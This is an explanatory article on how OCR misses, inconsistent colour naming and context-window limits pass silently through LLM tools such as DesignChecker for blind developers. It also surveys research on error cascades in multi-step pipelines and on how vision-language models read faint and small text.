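# How errors in text recognition, colour naming and input length pass through language-model tools and reach users

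## A design checker for blind developers and the three points where it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that has learned to continue text. Researchers and software companies build LLMs into tools that describe, judge or rewrite a user's input, such as a document or the code of a web page. Many of these tools are pipelines, programs in which the output of one step becomes the input of another. A pipeline might turn a screenshot into text, then look up colour values, then pass everything to an LLM that writes a report. A mistake in an early step can carry through to the report, which engineers call error propagation. Often the report still looks normal and carries no warning, in which case the mistake is called a silent error.

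Silent errors do the most damage where the person who receives the output cannot compare it with the original. *DesignChecker* (Huh and Pavel, 2024) describes a tool for people in that position, a browser extension that reviews the visual design of web pages for blind and low-vision web developers. These developers write code and check the result with a screen reader, software that turns the text on a page into speech or braille. A screen reader reads out the words but does not convey that they are bright yellow on blue, or that one button is slightly out of line with the rest. In a study with eight such developers, participants fixed more design problems with DesignChecker than with their usual methods.

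The tool depends on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Huh and Pavel identify three points where it may fail. Text recognition may fail where text and background have similar colours. GPT-4 may name colours inconsistently. It also accepts only about 8,100 tokens of input, so the tool cannot process websites with extensive code across several style files. Huh and Pavel did not explore how users react to errors, because no participant mentioned noticing incorrect feedback. The feedback may have contained no errors, or it may have contained errors that participants could not detect because they could not see the page.

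### Code, colours and tokens

HTML is the code for a page's content, and it marks what each piece is, such as a heading or a link. CSS is the code for the page's appearance. A CSS rule sets properties such as size, margin and colour for a group of elements, often identified by a shared class name. The browser builds the DOM, its live model of the page, from the HTML. It then applies the CSS rules to the elements in the DOM, works out the layout and draws the screen. Some facts about a page don't exist until the browser draws it. For instance, a paragraph's line breaks depend on the font and the available width, so the HTML doesn't show them.

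CSS usually gives a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. White is rgb(255, 255, 255). The shorter "hex" notation writes the same numbers in base 16, so #999999 means 153 of each, a medium grey. Colour naming means putting such a value into words. Researchers measure how different two colours look using colour difference, written ΔE, a distance designed to match human perception.

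Whether people can read a text depends largely on how far it differs from its background in brightness. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, sets a minimum for this in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The current version became a W3C Recommendation in October 2023 and an ISO standard in October 2025, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*, a reference page on software quality. The measure is the contrast ratio, for which W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives this formula:

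(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Two identical colours have a ratio of 1:1, and black on white has the maximum ratio, 1.05/0.05, or 21:1. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5:1, and large text needs at least 3:1. W3C took an older minimum of 3:1 for people with normal vision and multiplied it by 1.5 to compensate for the loss of contrast sensitivity typical of 20/40 eyesight, which gave 4.5:1.

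Take the grey #999999 on a white background. The procedure in W3C's *Technique G18* begins by dividing each colour channel by 255, which here gives 153/255 = 0.6. Screens do not emit light in proportion to these numbers, so the next step converts them:

((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.3185

Luminance is the weighted sum 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B. The weights add up to 1 and the three channels of a grey are equal, so L2 is 0.3185 as well. White has L1 = 1, so the contrast ratio is 1.05/0.3685, or about 2.85:1, far short of 4.5:1. To pass, a developer would have to darken the text to #767676, which gives about 4.54:1. A developer can do the whole calculation from two colour values in the CSS, without eyesight or a language model.

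DesignChecker uses Google's Document AI service for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the text in an image into machine-readable characters. According to Google Cloud's *Handle processing response*, the service returns the recognised text in blocks, paragraphs, lines and words, each with a position on the page and a confidence value.

An LLM's input and output are measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-4* lists a window of 8,192 tokens and no image support for the model, which the company now calls an older one. GPT-4 could therefore accept the code of a web page but not a picture of it. Vision-language models (VLMs) accept both text and images, and Huh and Pavel suggest that a later version of their tool could use one.

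### From the open page to the spoken report

A developer opens her page in Chrome and starts the extension. It copies the page's HTML and CSS, takes a screenshot and sends the screenshot to the OCR service. It also groups elements with the same CSS classes, so that one piece of advice can cover all the captions on a page. Then it runs seven checks.

| Check | What it works from | How it reaches a verdict |
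|---|---|---|
| Font size | HTML and CSS | At least 16 pixels for body text, 20 for titles |
| Font family | Fonts in the CSS | GPT-4, with a guideline that prefers sans-serif fonts |
| Line length | OCR of the screenshot, matched to the HTML | 50 to 75 characters a line in body text, no line break in a title |
| Margin and padding | HTML and CSS | At least 8 pixels between elements, 24 inside containers |
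| Alignment | Positions of elements | Looks for elements slightly off the line of their neighbours |
| Colour harmony | Colours from the CSS, the images and the screenshot | GPT-4, with the help of a palette generator |
| Colour contrast | Colours in the CSS | A formula and a fixed threshold |

OCR thus enters a single check. GPT-4 delivers the verdict in two, though it also writes suggestions, such as alternative colour values.

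The results open in a new window, laid out for a screen reader. The developer first hears how many issues there are in each category. She can then compare her page with written guidelines, with a website of her choice and with what is typical of similar sites. Next, the window lists the groups that break a guideline, each with a CSS change to fix it, followed by a collapsed list of the groups that pass. DesignChecker does not edit the page, so she changes the code herself. When she saves it, the analysis runs again and begins with a summary of what changed.

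The contrast check deserves a closer look, because it limits the harm from some faults elsewhere. Huh and Pavel did not use the W3C ratio for it. They chose the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), which puts light and dark on a different scale and treats dark text on a light background differently from the reverse. With the constants in Myndex's *apca-w3*, the algorithm's official code, dark text on a light background scores

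Lc = 100 × [(Y of background^0.56 − Y of text^0.57) × 1.14 − 0.027]

where Y is a luminance much like L above. For #999999, Y is about 0.2935, and for white it is 1, so the pair scores about Lc 55. DesignChecker's threshold is Lc 74.7, close to the Lc 75 that Accessible Reading Technologies sets as the minimum for body text. The grey fails on either measure.

The two measures do not always agree. On the thresholds alone, #767676 text on white just passes the W3C standard but fails in DesignChecker, at about Lc 72. White text on #7A7A7A fails the standard, at about 4.3:1, but just passes in DesignChecker. Huh and Pavel present APCA as the method of WCAG 3, the next generation of the guidelines, but Roselli (2026) recounts in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026* that the working group had removed it from the draft in July 2023. W3C's *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)*, part of the WCAG 3 draft,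 still has a placeholder for the measure. A pass from DesignChecker is decent evidence that text is readable, but a developer who has to meet the current standard would also need to calculate the contrast ratio.

### Faint text that OCR does not read

To measure line length, DesignChecker must match each line in the screenshot to its HTML element. The OCR service returns positions as fractions of the image, which the tool converts to pixels, so a line that begins a quarter of the way across a 1,200-pixel-wide page begins at pixel 300. The tool then scores each possible pairing of line and element on how close the two are and how similar their text is. They count as close if their bounding boxes overlap or are within 50 pixels of each other.

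The checker measures similarity with a modified Levenshtein distance. The ordinary version counts how many single characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. If OCR misreads "modern" as "modem", the distance is 2. This version would be useless for long paragraphs, because a 300-character paragraph is at least 240 edits away from any one of its 60-character lines, even if OCR reads the line perfectly. Huh and Pavel therefore adjust the score by the ratio of the lengths, so that one paragraph can match several lines and several side-by-side elements can match one line.

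Misread letters do little harm in this design because the correct wording is in the HTML, and OCR is needed only to find where the lines begin and end. Misreading "modern" as "modem", for example, shortens a line by one character.

A line that OCR misses altogether is more serious. Suppose a page has a paragraph in very pale grey on white, with lines of 110 characters, and the OCR service returns nothing for it. The matching step then has no line to attach to the paragraph, so the check has no length to compare with the limit of 75, and the developer hears no complaint about long lines. Huh and Pavel do not describe what happens to an element without a match. The checker might leave it out of the results or, worse, list it as a pass, which would tell the developer that an overlong line is fine. A partial miss could also mislead her. If OCR picked up only the first line of a two-line title,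 the title would look like a proper one-line title.

The OCR output offers little help in catching such a gap. The service gives confidence values only for text it has found, so overlooked text has none. Google Cloud's *Enterprise Document OCR* describes an optional quality score that can flag a page as faint or its text as too small, but the score applies to the page as a whole. Google Cloud recommends it for scans and photographs, and a browser screenshot is neither. It also cautions that the score can raise false alarms on digital documents with no defects. Huh and Pavel mention neither confidence values nor quality scores in their account of the pipeline.

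In the simplest case, the contrast check helps the developer recover from the OCR failure. It takes the text and background colours from the CSS, so it works whether or not OCR has read anything. She gets a contrast warning for the pale paragraph, darkens the text and saves. The analysis runs again, and OCR can now probably read the lines, so the second report includes the warning about their length. As long as she acts on the contrast warning, the OCR failure delays the length warning by only one round of editing.

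This only works if the colours in the CSS match those on the screen, which they sometimes don't. Browsers smooth the edges of letters, and W3C notes that thin or unusual fonts can look much fainter than the colour in the code. It still tells testers to take colours from the code, because web authors can't control smoothing on the reader's machine, and DesignChecker does the same. Hairline text can therefore pass the contrast check but be too faint for OCR, without the report showing the problem. Text over a photograph raises a similar problem, because the CSS may not contain the background colour that the reader sees. Words inside an image are not HTML text, although the W3C contrast minimum applies to them too.

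For an extra fee, Google's service can estimate the text and background colour of each word from the image. The tool could have used these estimates as a second contrast reading for thin text and text over photographs, at least for words that OCR had found. Huh and Pavel do not report how faint text must be before OCR misses it, so this would have to be measured.

### Colour names that do not fit

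A wrong colour name goes straight to the developer. DesignChecker collects the colours that the CSS sets for text, backgrounds and borders, adds three main colours from images, and has GPT-4 translate the values into words for a summary of the colour scheme. Huh and Pavel chose names because blind developers often prefer them to raw numbers, and used GPT-4 because existing lists of names cover only some colours or offer labels like "grey1" or "island dream".

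The tool sends GPT-4 a prompt, or instruction, to assess how consistent and harmonious the page's colours are. The prompt includes a sample answer that uses the name "Soft Pastel Blue" for both rgb(168, 180, 255) and rgb(194, 206, 255), but it has no list of permitted names and no rule for when two colours should share one. The tool runs GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0.2, GPT-4 usually produces the most likely wording but can still produce a less likely one, so the same blue may have one name before an edit and another after it. A developer who hears the new name could think that her edit had changed a colour she never touched.

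In the examples that Huh and Pavel print, the RGB value often appears next to the colour name, so the developer can hear whether the numbers have changed. She can also copy the numbers instead of the name, which is safer because the tool's colour names can differ in meaning from the same names in CSS. In one example, the tool describes a reference website as using "dark green" for text, with the value rgb(0, 30, 29), and "medium sea green" for borders, with the value rgb(64, 186, 155). Without the spaces, both are valid CSS colour names, but `darkgreen` means rgb(0, 100, 0) and `mediumseagreen` means rgb(60, 179, 113).

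A developer who wanted the look of the reference site and typed `darkgreen` would get plainly green text where the original is almost black. Its contrast with white would be about 7.4:1, down from about 17.4:1. That is still comfortably readable, so the contrast check would correctly raise no warning, but she would have a different colour from the one she meant to borrow. Using the colour's numeric values would have prevented this. However, the name was meant to tell her how the text looks, and she cannot judge from the numbers whether "dark green" is a fair description.

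A bad colour name does not affect DesignChecker's colour suggestions, because the tool generates them separately. It extracts five dominant colours from the screenshot and takes the first that is not black, white or grey. It feeds this colour to a palette generator from Google's Material Design system, which returns a set of colours with roles, such as "surface" for backgrounds and "on surface" for the text on top of them. GPT-4 then receives the palette as hex values and the page's code, without any colour names from the earlier summary, and assigns the colours to elements.

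GPT-4 can make a new mistake at this point. The prompt restricts it to the intended colour pairs, which have enough contrast, but it may combine colours in other ways. If the developer adopts an illegible pair, the contrast check will flag it on the next run, because it calculates contrast from the new CSS. But no formula in the pipeline tests GPT-4's verdict on harmony, which it gives in the same answer as the colour names, and the developer cannot check that verdict by looking at the page.

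### Code that exceeds the input limit

Large websites also run into the context window limit in the prompt for colour suggestions. Of the three GPT-4 prompts that Huh and Pavel publish, only this one has slots for the page's HTML and CSS. It ends with a space for "Output CSS" and forbids the model to remove any existing class, so the answer should be about as long as the original stylesheet. The instructions, HTML, CSS and answer must all fit into 8,192 tokens.

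If the instructions take 700 tokens, about 7,500 remain for the HTML plus twice the CSS. If the HTML and CSS are equally long, each can have about 2,500 tokens, which is enough for a simple blog post with a short stylesheet. The pages that participants edited in the study were this size, with 20 and 25 HTML elements and everything in one file, so the study did not test the limit.

Huh and Pavel write that the pipeline "cannot process" websites with extensive code spanning multiple CSS files. They do not write that it shortens the code, which would be very different for the developer. If a request fails because it is too long, she gets an error message, a report without colour suggestions, or no report at all. Huh and Pavel do not say which, but in each case she has some chance of realising that advice is missing, and she can then ask a sighted colleague or try a smaller page.

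Truncation, or cutting off part of an input to make the rest fit, would leave the developer worse off. If a pipeline kept the first 2,500 tokens of a stylesheet and dropped the rest, including the rules for the footer, GPT-4 would return suggestions for only the header and the article. The developer would hear a report that sounded complete and could easily conclude that the footer needed no changes. The published account of DesignChecker doesn't indicate that it works this way, but any tool that must fit long code into a fixed window could.

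DesignChecker does not need GPT-4 to produce the results of most of its checks. It calculates font size, spacing, alignment and contrast from the page, so a differently built version could have reported those results for a site of any length and stated that colour suggestions were unavailable. Huh and Pavel describe the length limit as applying to the whole pipeline.

The 8,192-token limit is out of date. OpenAI's next version of the model had a window of 128,000 tokens, nearly sixteen times as large, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo*. For this prompt, the larger window would have solved only part of the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo could return at most 4,096 tokens in one answer. A stylesheet longer than that could have fitted into the prompt, but the model could not have returned all of it in one answer.

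## Theory: how an error in one step affects the final output

The simplest estimate of a pipeline's reliability multiplies the success rates of its steps. Take three invented figures: OCR reads a paragraph correctly 95% of the time, an LLM gives its colour a fair name 90% of the time, and the code of 80% of websites fits into the context window. If the steps fail independently of each other, the chance that all three succeed is

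0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Almost a third of the reports would contain a fault, even though each step looks fairly reliable. Longer chains fail more often. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the example of ten items that are each correct 90% of the time, which are all correct only about 35% of the time. *GraphFlow* (2026) uses a rate measured in a clinical workflow system, where 97.08% of calls to other systems succeeded. At that rate, five independent calls in a row would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

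### Where multiplication misleads

The product is the chance that every step succeeds, which is often not what a developer needs to know. DesignChecker uses OCR only to check line length, so a wrong colour name doesn't affect its advice on line length. The 0.80 also differs from the other two figures because a website that is too long for the model is too long on every run. For any one developer, the figure is therefore either 1 or 0. If her site fits, the other two steps both succeed 85.5% of the time. The 0.80 is an average over other people's websites, so it doesn't help a developer whose site is too long.

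Later steps can also repair an error. With two steps in series, the chance of a correct result is

P(first right) × P(second right if first right) + P(first wrong) × P(second right if first wrong)

The plain product keeps only the first term. If the second step gets 90% of good inputs and 60% of bad ones right (invented figures again), the total is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885, compared with 0.855 for the product. DesignChecker recovers from a bad input in a similar way when it matches a misread "modem" to the paragraph that contains "modern". A later step can also hide an error instead of correcting it, as when an LLM rewrites garbled OCR output as a fluent but wrong sentence and removes the only sign of the error.

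The chance that two steps both succeed also depends on whether their failures are correlated. It equals the product of their success rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Two steps that each fail on 10% of pages both succeed on 81% of pages if their failures are independent, 90% if they always fail on the same pages, and 80% if they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that good estimates of each step's reliability are not enough to give a good estimate for the whole run of an agent, an LLM-based program that plans and acts over many steps.

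*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives a formula in which positively correlated errors make complete success less likely than the product of the steps' success rates. The formula gives the wrong result when two steps fail on the same 10% of pages. It allows complete success on at most 75% of pages, but both steps succeed on 90%.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers measure success rates. If they test each step only on runs in which every earlier step succeeded, multiplying the rates gives the exact chance that all steps succeed, even when errors are correlated. If they test each step on all runs, including those spoiled by earlier errors, the product counts the same errors twice. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models this effect by setting a step's failure rate to its rate on clean input plus a constant times the sum of all earlier failure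 rates. In an invented example with a clean rate of 5% and a constant of 0.5, three steps fail 5%, 7.5% and 11.25% of the time. Multiplying their success rates gives 78%, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.95³, or about 86%.

Errors matter most to users when they are concentrated in the text that most needs a warning. Suppose a page has 100 paragraphs, 10 of them faint, and OCR misses 5, all of them faint. It reads 95% of all the paragraphs but only 50% of the faint ones. A second check that also worked from the screenshot would probably miss the same five, so both checks would fail on 5% of the paragraphs. Multiplying the two error rates, which assumes the errors are independent, gives only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). DesignChecker's contrast check avoids this problem because it takes its colours from the CSS.

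### How far a small error spreads

A success rate treats all errors alike, but a line position that is off by two pixels is not as bad as one that is off by two hundred. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a limit for the size of the error after each step k:

error after step k ≤ ε_k + L_k × error after step k − 1

Here ε_k is the largest error that step k can add, and L_k is the most by which it can multiply an error it receives. Suppose the first step is off by at most 2 units, the second triples the error it receives and adds none, and the third halves the error it receives and adds up to 1. The final error is then at most 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 4. A step that calculates its result exactly, such as a contrast formula, has an ε of zero, but it still passes on any error in the colours it receives.

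Cut-offs fit this scheme badly because no single multiplier works well for every input. For example, DesignChecker flags lines longer than 75 characters. If a misreading shortens a line by one character, DesignChecker still passes a 60-character line and still flags a 90-character one, but it now passes a 76-character line that it should flag.

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured both gradual spread and sudden jumps in working systems. They ran pipelines repeatedly on the same input and compared each step's output between runs. For every connection between two steps they calculated a sensitivity, the average of this ratio:

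change in the later step's output / change in the earlier step's output

A value above 1 means the later step amplifies changes, and a value below 1 means it absorbs them. Depending on the type of output, change is measured by whether two labels differ, how little two sets of documents overlap, or how far apart two texts are in meaning. Two of the pipelines were chat assistants that companies use in production, and the third was a public question-answering program.

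| Pipeline | Connection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | Rewritten query → document search | 1.13 |
| First assistant | Document search → answer | 0.31 |
| Second assistant | Fast planner → ranking of documents | 9.02 |
| Second assistant | Ranking of documents → answer | 0.34 |
| Question-answering program | First query → second query | 3.23 |
| Question-answering program | Second search → answer | 0.28 |

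On these connections, changes grew early on and shrank between the documents and the answer, perhaps because an answer uses only part of what a search returns. For the rewritten query in the first assistant, the average ratio was 1.13 but the median was 0.65, so most changes shrank while a minority grew, some about sevenfold. A second measure, occurrence-lift, is the chance that the later output changes when the earlier one does, minus the chance that it changes when the earlier one does not. It was 0.994 for the same connection, so practically any rewording of the query altered the search results.

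Nilayam and Nayak predict the effect along a path by multiplying the sensitivities along it. In the first assistant, one path runs from a step that classifies the user's message, through the planner, to the answer. Its sensitivities were 0.857 and 1.069, which gives a predicted effect of 0.916. The measured effect was 0.879. This method assumes that a sensitivity is the same for small and large changes, and it covers one path at a time, although several may connect the same two steps.

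The final output can jump when a change in one step's output sends the pipeline down a different route, such as one that skips the document search. The smallest change that does this is called the bifurcation threshold. For the query rewriter, it is estimated at about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no change. The true value may be lower, because few small changes were tested.

All of this concerns change between runs, and a change is not always an error. The distance between runs can also miss an error. If an LLM called rgb(0, 30, 29) "dark green" on every run, the distance would be zero, but the name would still mislead. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring error by planting false information in one run and comparing it with an undisturbed run.

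The REPA model separates how much of an earlier error reaches a step's input from how the step responds to it. It represents each with a matrix because it tracks several kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevance, and one kind can lead to another. Multiplying the matrices along the workflow predicts how strongly an earlier error will affect the final output. The predicted ranking of test conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. REPA assumes that an error's effect grows in proportion to its size, and it relies on an LLM to score the errors.

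### How a false figure loses its origin

Errors can also change form between steps. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four LLM agents that writes financial analyses. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report and the fourth reviews it. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text.

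In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the $63.1 billion in the filing. The second uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The third writes that Boeing faced cost pressure because of its supply chain, and the fourth approves the report as well reasoned. Anyone with the filing could easily have caught the original mistake, but the fourth agent can only check whether the figure, the growth rate and the explanation agree with each other, and they do.

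Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures after the first step. A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. A simple program that compared numbers with reference figures caught 91.9% and 67.1% respectively. Even so, about 70% of the errors remained detectable at every stage by at least one of the two methods.

Singh and Pawar describe the process with a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one. A false statement passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and finally "invisible". They placed a check, or gate, at each of the three transitions. An error escaped the first gate with a probability of 24.6%, the second with 48.3% and the third with 89.3%. Multiplying these probabilities predicts that 10.6% of errors should survive all three gates. The measured share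 was 16.2%, compared with 60.7% without any check and 58.4% with a single check at the end. They advise placing the first gate right after the first step, while errors are still raw figures, and consider the third gate hardly worth adding.

The advice seems sound, but the model behind it is weaker than these numbers make it look. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Of the 85 errors that got past the first gate, the other two caught only 5, or 6%, compared with the 57% expected from the escape rates. The gates all used the same matching method and largely missed the same errors. A fairly small share of errors still survived, partly because many errors disappear without any gate, as almost 40% did in the unprotected chain.

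The comparison with the end check is also uneven, because the gates passed corrections on to the next agent, whereas the end check could only flag an error in a finished report. The gates also needed reference figures, which a tool in daily use may not have. DesignChecker has the HTML as a reference for a page's wording, but it has no reference for whether "dark green" is a fair name for a colour.

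A more direct remedy is to let later steps see the original again. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that hand-overs between LLM steps lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. Its repair repeats the original problem to the step after the hand-over that lost information. On a set of arithmetic problems, adding filler text of a similar length instead recovered no accuracy, so the missing problem had caused the loss.

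### Chains that keep the original in view

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested chains in which every agent sees the original prompt and all earlier answers. They split each answer into single claims, scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported) and took the average, h. They then followed h down the chain with three measures:

- relative propagation, the change from one agent to the next divided by the earlier score
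- cumulative change, the last score minus the first
- the amplification factor, the last score divided by the first

Across chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The cumulative change was −0.150, and the amplification factor, the final score divided by the initial one, was about 0.645.

The choice of models explains part of this. LLaMA-3-70B's average score in the main runs matches the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches that of the first agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA last, so the amplification factor mixes the effect of position with the difference between the two models. Runs in other orders help to separate these effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, which suggests that seeing earlier answers does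 help.

Jamshidi and colleagues also traced how individual claims changed from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted another 11.4%, and 3.8% were true claims that it distorted or needlessly removed. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. Deleting an unsupported claim can lower the score just as correcting it can, but the reader loses whatever the claim was about. A blind developer whose tool deleted a true warning would have no way of knowing it had existed.

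### What happens to a signal of doubt

A wrong result does less harm if it arrives with a warning. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed what happens to signals of doubt, such as confidence values, as they pass between steps. For each signal, they record what it is about, what decision it serves, where it is available, whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. They sort the research by who uses the signal: the model itself within a single request, another component of the system, or people and organisations outside it. Research is most developed for the first group and sparse for the last.

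A signal can reach the next step and still be misleading. Xia and colleagues use the term "semantic drift" for a change in a value's meaning when another step converts it. In object drift, a later step treats uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another. For example, an OCR confidence of 0.97 in the word "modern" doesn't show that OCR found 97% of the words on the page. In a role mismatch, a value that was good enough for ranking results is used to decide whether to release a result at all.

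Xia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general theory of when a confidence value remains valid after one step hands it to the next. Even if each step is well calibrated, so that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure, the confidence values alone don't give the chance that all the steps are right, because that also depends on whether their errors coincide. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps.

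QUIVER, REPA, the Markov model and the cascade metrics all come from systems built around LLM calls. Their formulas could include an OCR or colour-naming step, but the values would need to be measured again. Most of them would still have difficulty with a paragraph that OCR misses, because the omission leaves no false claim to trace and no confidence value to pass on.

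## Experiments on reading faint and small text

The risk that OCR misses a paragraph depends on how faint and how small text can be before a machine fails to read it. Experiments from 2026 give fairly firm size limits, including for current models. The contrast limits are less certain because an experiment that varied contrast step by step used small, older models.

### Why machines lose faint text

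Older OCR programs begin with binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white, and then look for lines and letters in the result. The simplest version uses one cut-off for the whole image. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, a cut-off of 128 keeps black text but turns text in the grey #999999, which has the value 153, white, so it disappears into the background before the program tries to recognise any letters. Using a separate cut-off for each part of the page helps, but a faint line next to a black heading may still turn white.

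Newer engines use neural networks, which typically mark the regions that look like text before reading them. If the network gives a region too low a score, the engine never reads it. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) observed this kind of miss in the open-source engine EasyOCR. On images with small text, its detector marked the large print but missed the fine print.

A VLM reads the text in an image without a separate step to find it. It cuts the image into small squares, 16 pixels wide in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and an image encoder turns the squares into numbers. Another layer converts these numbers into the same form as word tokens. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, using both the image and the words it has already written.

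Faint letters only slightly change the numbers that represent the image, so the words a VLM has already written have more influence on the next one. Tang and Shin point out that on a food label, for example, "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts". A VLM can therefore get "Calories" right from a smudge, but it can write the word just as fluently where the label has a different one.

### Grey text on a white page

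In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how fading text affects four open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions about Wikipedia passages and rendered each one, with up to 600 characters of its passage, as an 800 by 600 pixel image. The text was in one of six greys on white. In one version they kept a single wrong word in black, choosing the word in the passage closest in meaning to the right answer, and counted how often a model's answer contained it.

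| Grey value | Contrast with white | ΔE from white | IDEFICS2 | LLaVA-Mistral | LLaVA-Vicuna | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9:1 | 100 | 24% | 27% | 19% | 4% |
| 16 | 19.0:1 | 95 | 23% | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 64 | 10.4:1 | 73 | 24% | 26% | 20% | 4% |
| 128 | 3.9:1 | 46 | 27% | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| 192 | 1.8:1 | 22 | 32% | 24% | 22% | 5% |
| 240 | 1.1:1 | 5 | 36% | 27% | 25% | 6% |

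The contrast ratios come from the W3C formula and the ΔE values from the standard 1976 formula. Only the three darkest of the six greys meet the W3C minimum contrast for ordinary text.

Fading the text made IDEFICS2 repeat the decoy on 12 more of the 100 images. Qwen2-VL repeated it on only two more, which could easily be chance. IDEFICS2 already repeated the decoy on 24% of images at grey value 1. Faintness does not explain this, because the surrounding text is almost black at that value and the decoy hardly stands out.

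Three of the models were bad at the task even before the text faded. Ide and colleagues scored answers with F1, which combines the share of an answer's words that are correct with the share of the correct words it contains. A perfect answer scores 1. Averaged over the six greys, Qwen2-VL scored 0.745 and the other three about 0.05. Wordy answers may explain part of the low scores, since F1 penalises every extra word, but IDEFICS2, whose error rate rose, still seldom gave a good answer. When the right answer was the word left in black, Qwen2-VL's score rose to 0.828.

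In a simpler test, the models had to read single words at various contrasts and font sizes. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast (ΔE), and the position of that range depended on the model and the font size. A slightly paler grey could therefore make a tool miss text that it would otherwise read. A cut-off that a developer measures for one model may be wrong for another.

Colour also affected how the models judged sentiment. Ide and colleagues asked them to classify short sentences containing both positive and negative words as positive, neutral or negative. Colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL's average rating by up to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. Qwen2-VL, which had copied the fewest decoys, was the most sensitive to colour. On longer texts with the positive words in one half and the negative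 words in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL's rating, which always matched the sentiment of the second half.

These numbers should not be applied to current models, because Alibaba alone has released several generations since Qwen2-VL. In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 newer models on 7,093 document tasks. They analysed the results of six leading models by type of image, and most of the six still did worse on low-resolution and blurred images than on clear ones. Dense small text also remained difficult. On tasks with screens, Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 84 and 87 out of 100. Peng and colleagues deliberately kept difficult cases, so an ordinary screenshot is probably easier. They labelled every image for ten factors, including image quality and lighting but not contrast between text and background.

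### How small text can be

Tang and Shin measured how text size affects the accuracy of current models. They asked volunteers to film text, such as the print on a food package, while walking backwards for about eight seconds. Each video shows the same words at many sizes, and the first close-up provides the correct transcript. The median height of the text fell from 28 pixels in the first sampled frame to 11 in the last. Accuracy began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels high.

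Models can read clean digital text at much smaller sizes. On 50 computer-generated eye charts, most of the commercial models that Tang and Shin tested read at least 90% of the characters at about 5 pixels. Older models failed at larger sizes, GPT-4o at 7.2 pixels and GPT-5 at 6.3. At 4 pixels, even GPT-6 Astra read only 27% of the characters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 read 40%. The fourfold difference in readable size between film and eye charts presumably comes from blur, viewing angle and video compression, which browser screenshots do not have.

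Ordinary web text should therefore be large enough, as long as nothing shrinks the screenshot. Capital letters in 16-pixel Arial are about 11.5 pixels tall. A screenshot of a long page might measure 1,280 by 8,000 pixels, or 10.2 million pixels, and a model that accepts at most 1 million pixels would have to shrink each side to about 31% of its length. The capitals would then be 3.6 pixels tall, too small for most of the models in the eye-chart test. Input limits vary widely. Tang and Shin capped images at about 1 million pixels for Hawkeye, the model they trained, while the Qwen3-VL models it builds on accept up to 16.8 million.

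Conventional OCR engines performed worst on the films. On the sharp first frames, Google's Vision service scored 0.82 on an F1 measure that ignores word order, not far behind the smaller version of Hawkeye at 0.89. Over all frames, the smaller Hawkeye scored 0.73, EasyOCR 0.30 and Tesseract, a long-established open-source engine, 0.16. Hawkeye had an advantage because it was trained on other films from the same collection as the test films.

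A model can also miss small text while reading the large text correctly. In one example, Tang and Shin photographed a Reddit page on a monitor. Two Qwen3-VL models each transcribed only one post title, although the page had 47 text regions. Hawkeye also read the sidebar, the post and the next title. Tang and Shin chose the example because Hawkeye did well on it, so the failure may not be typical. A blind user who heard only the title would have no reason to suspect that the page contained more.

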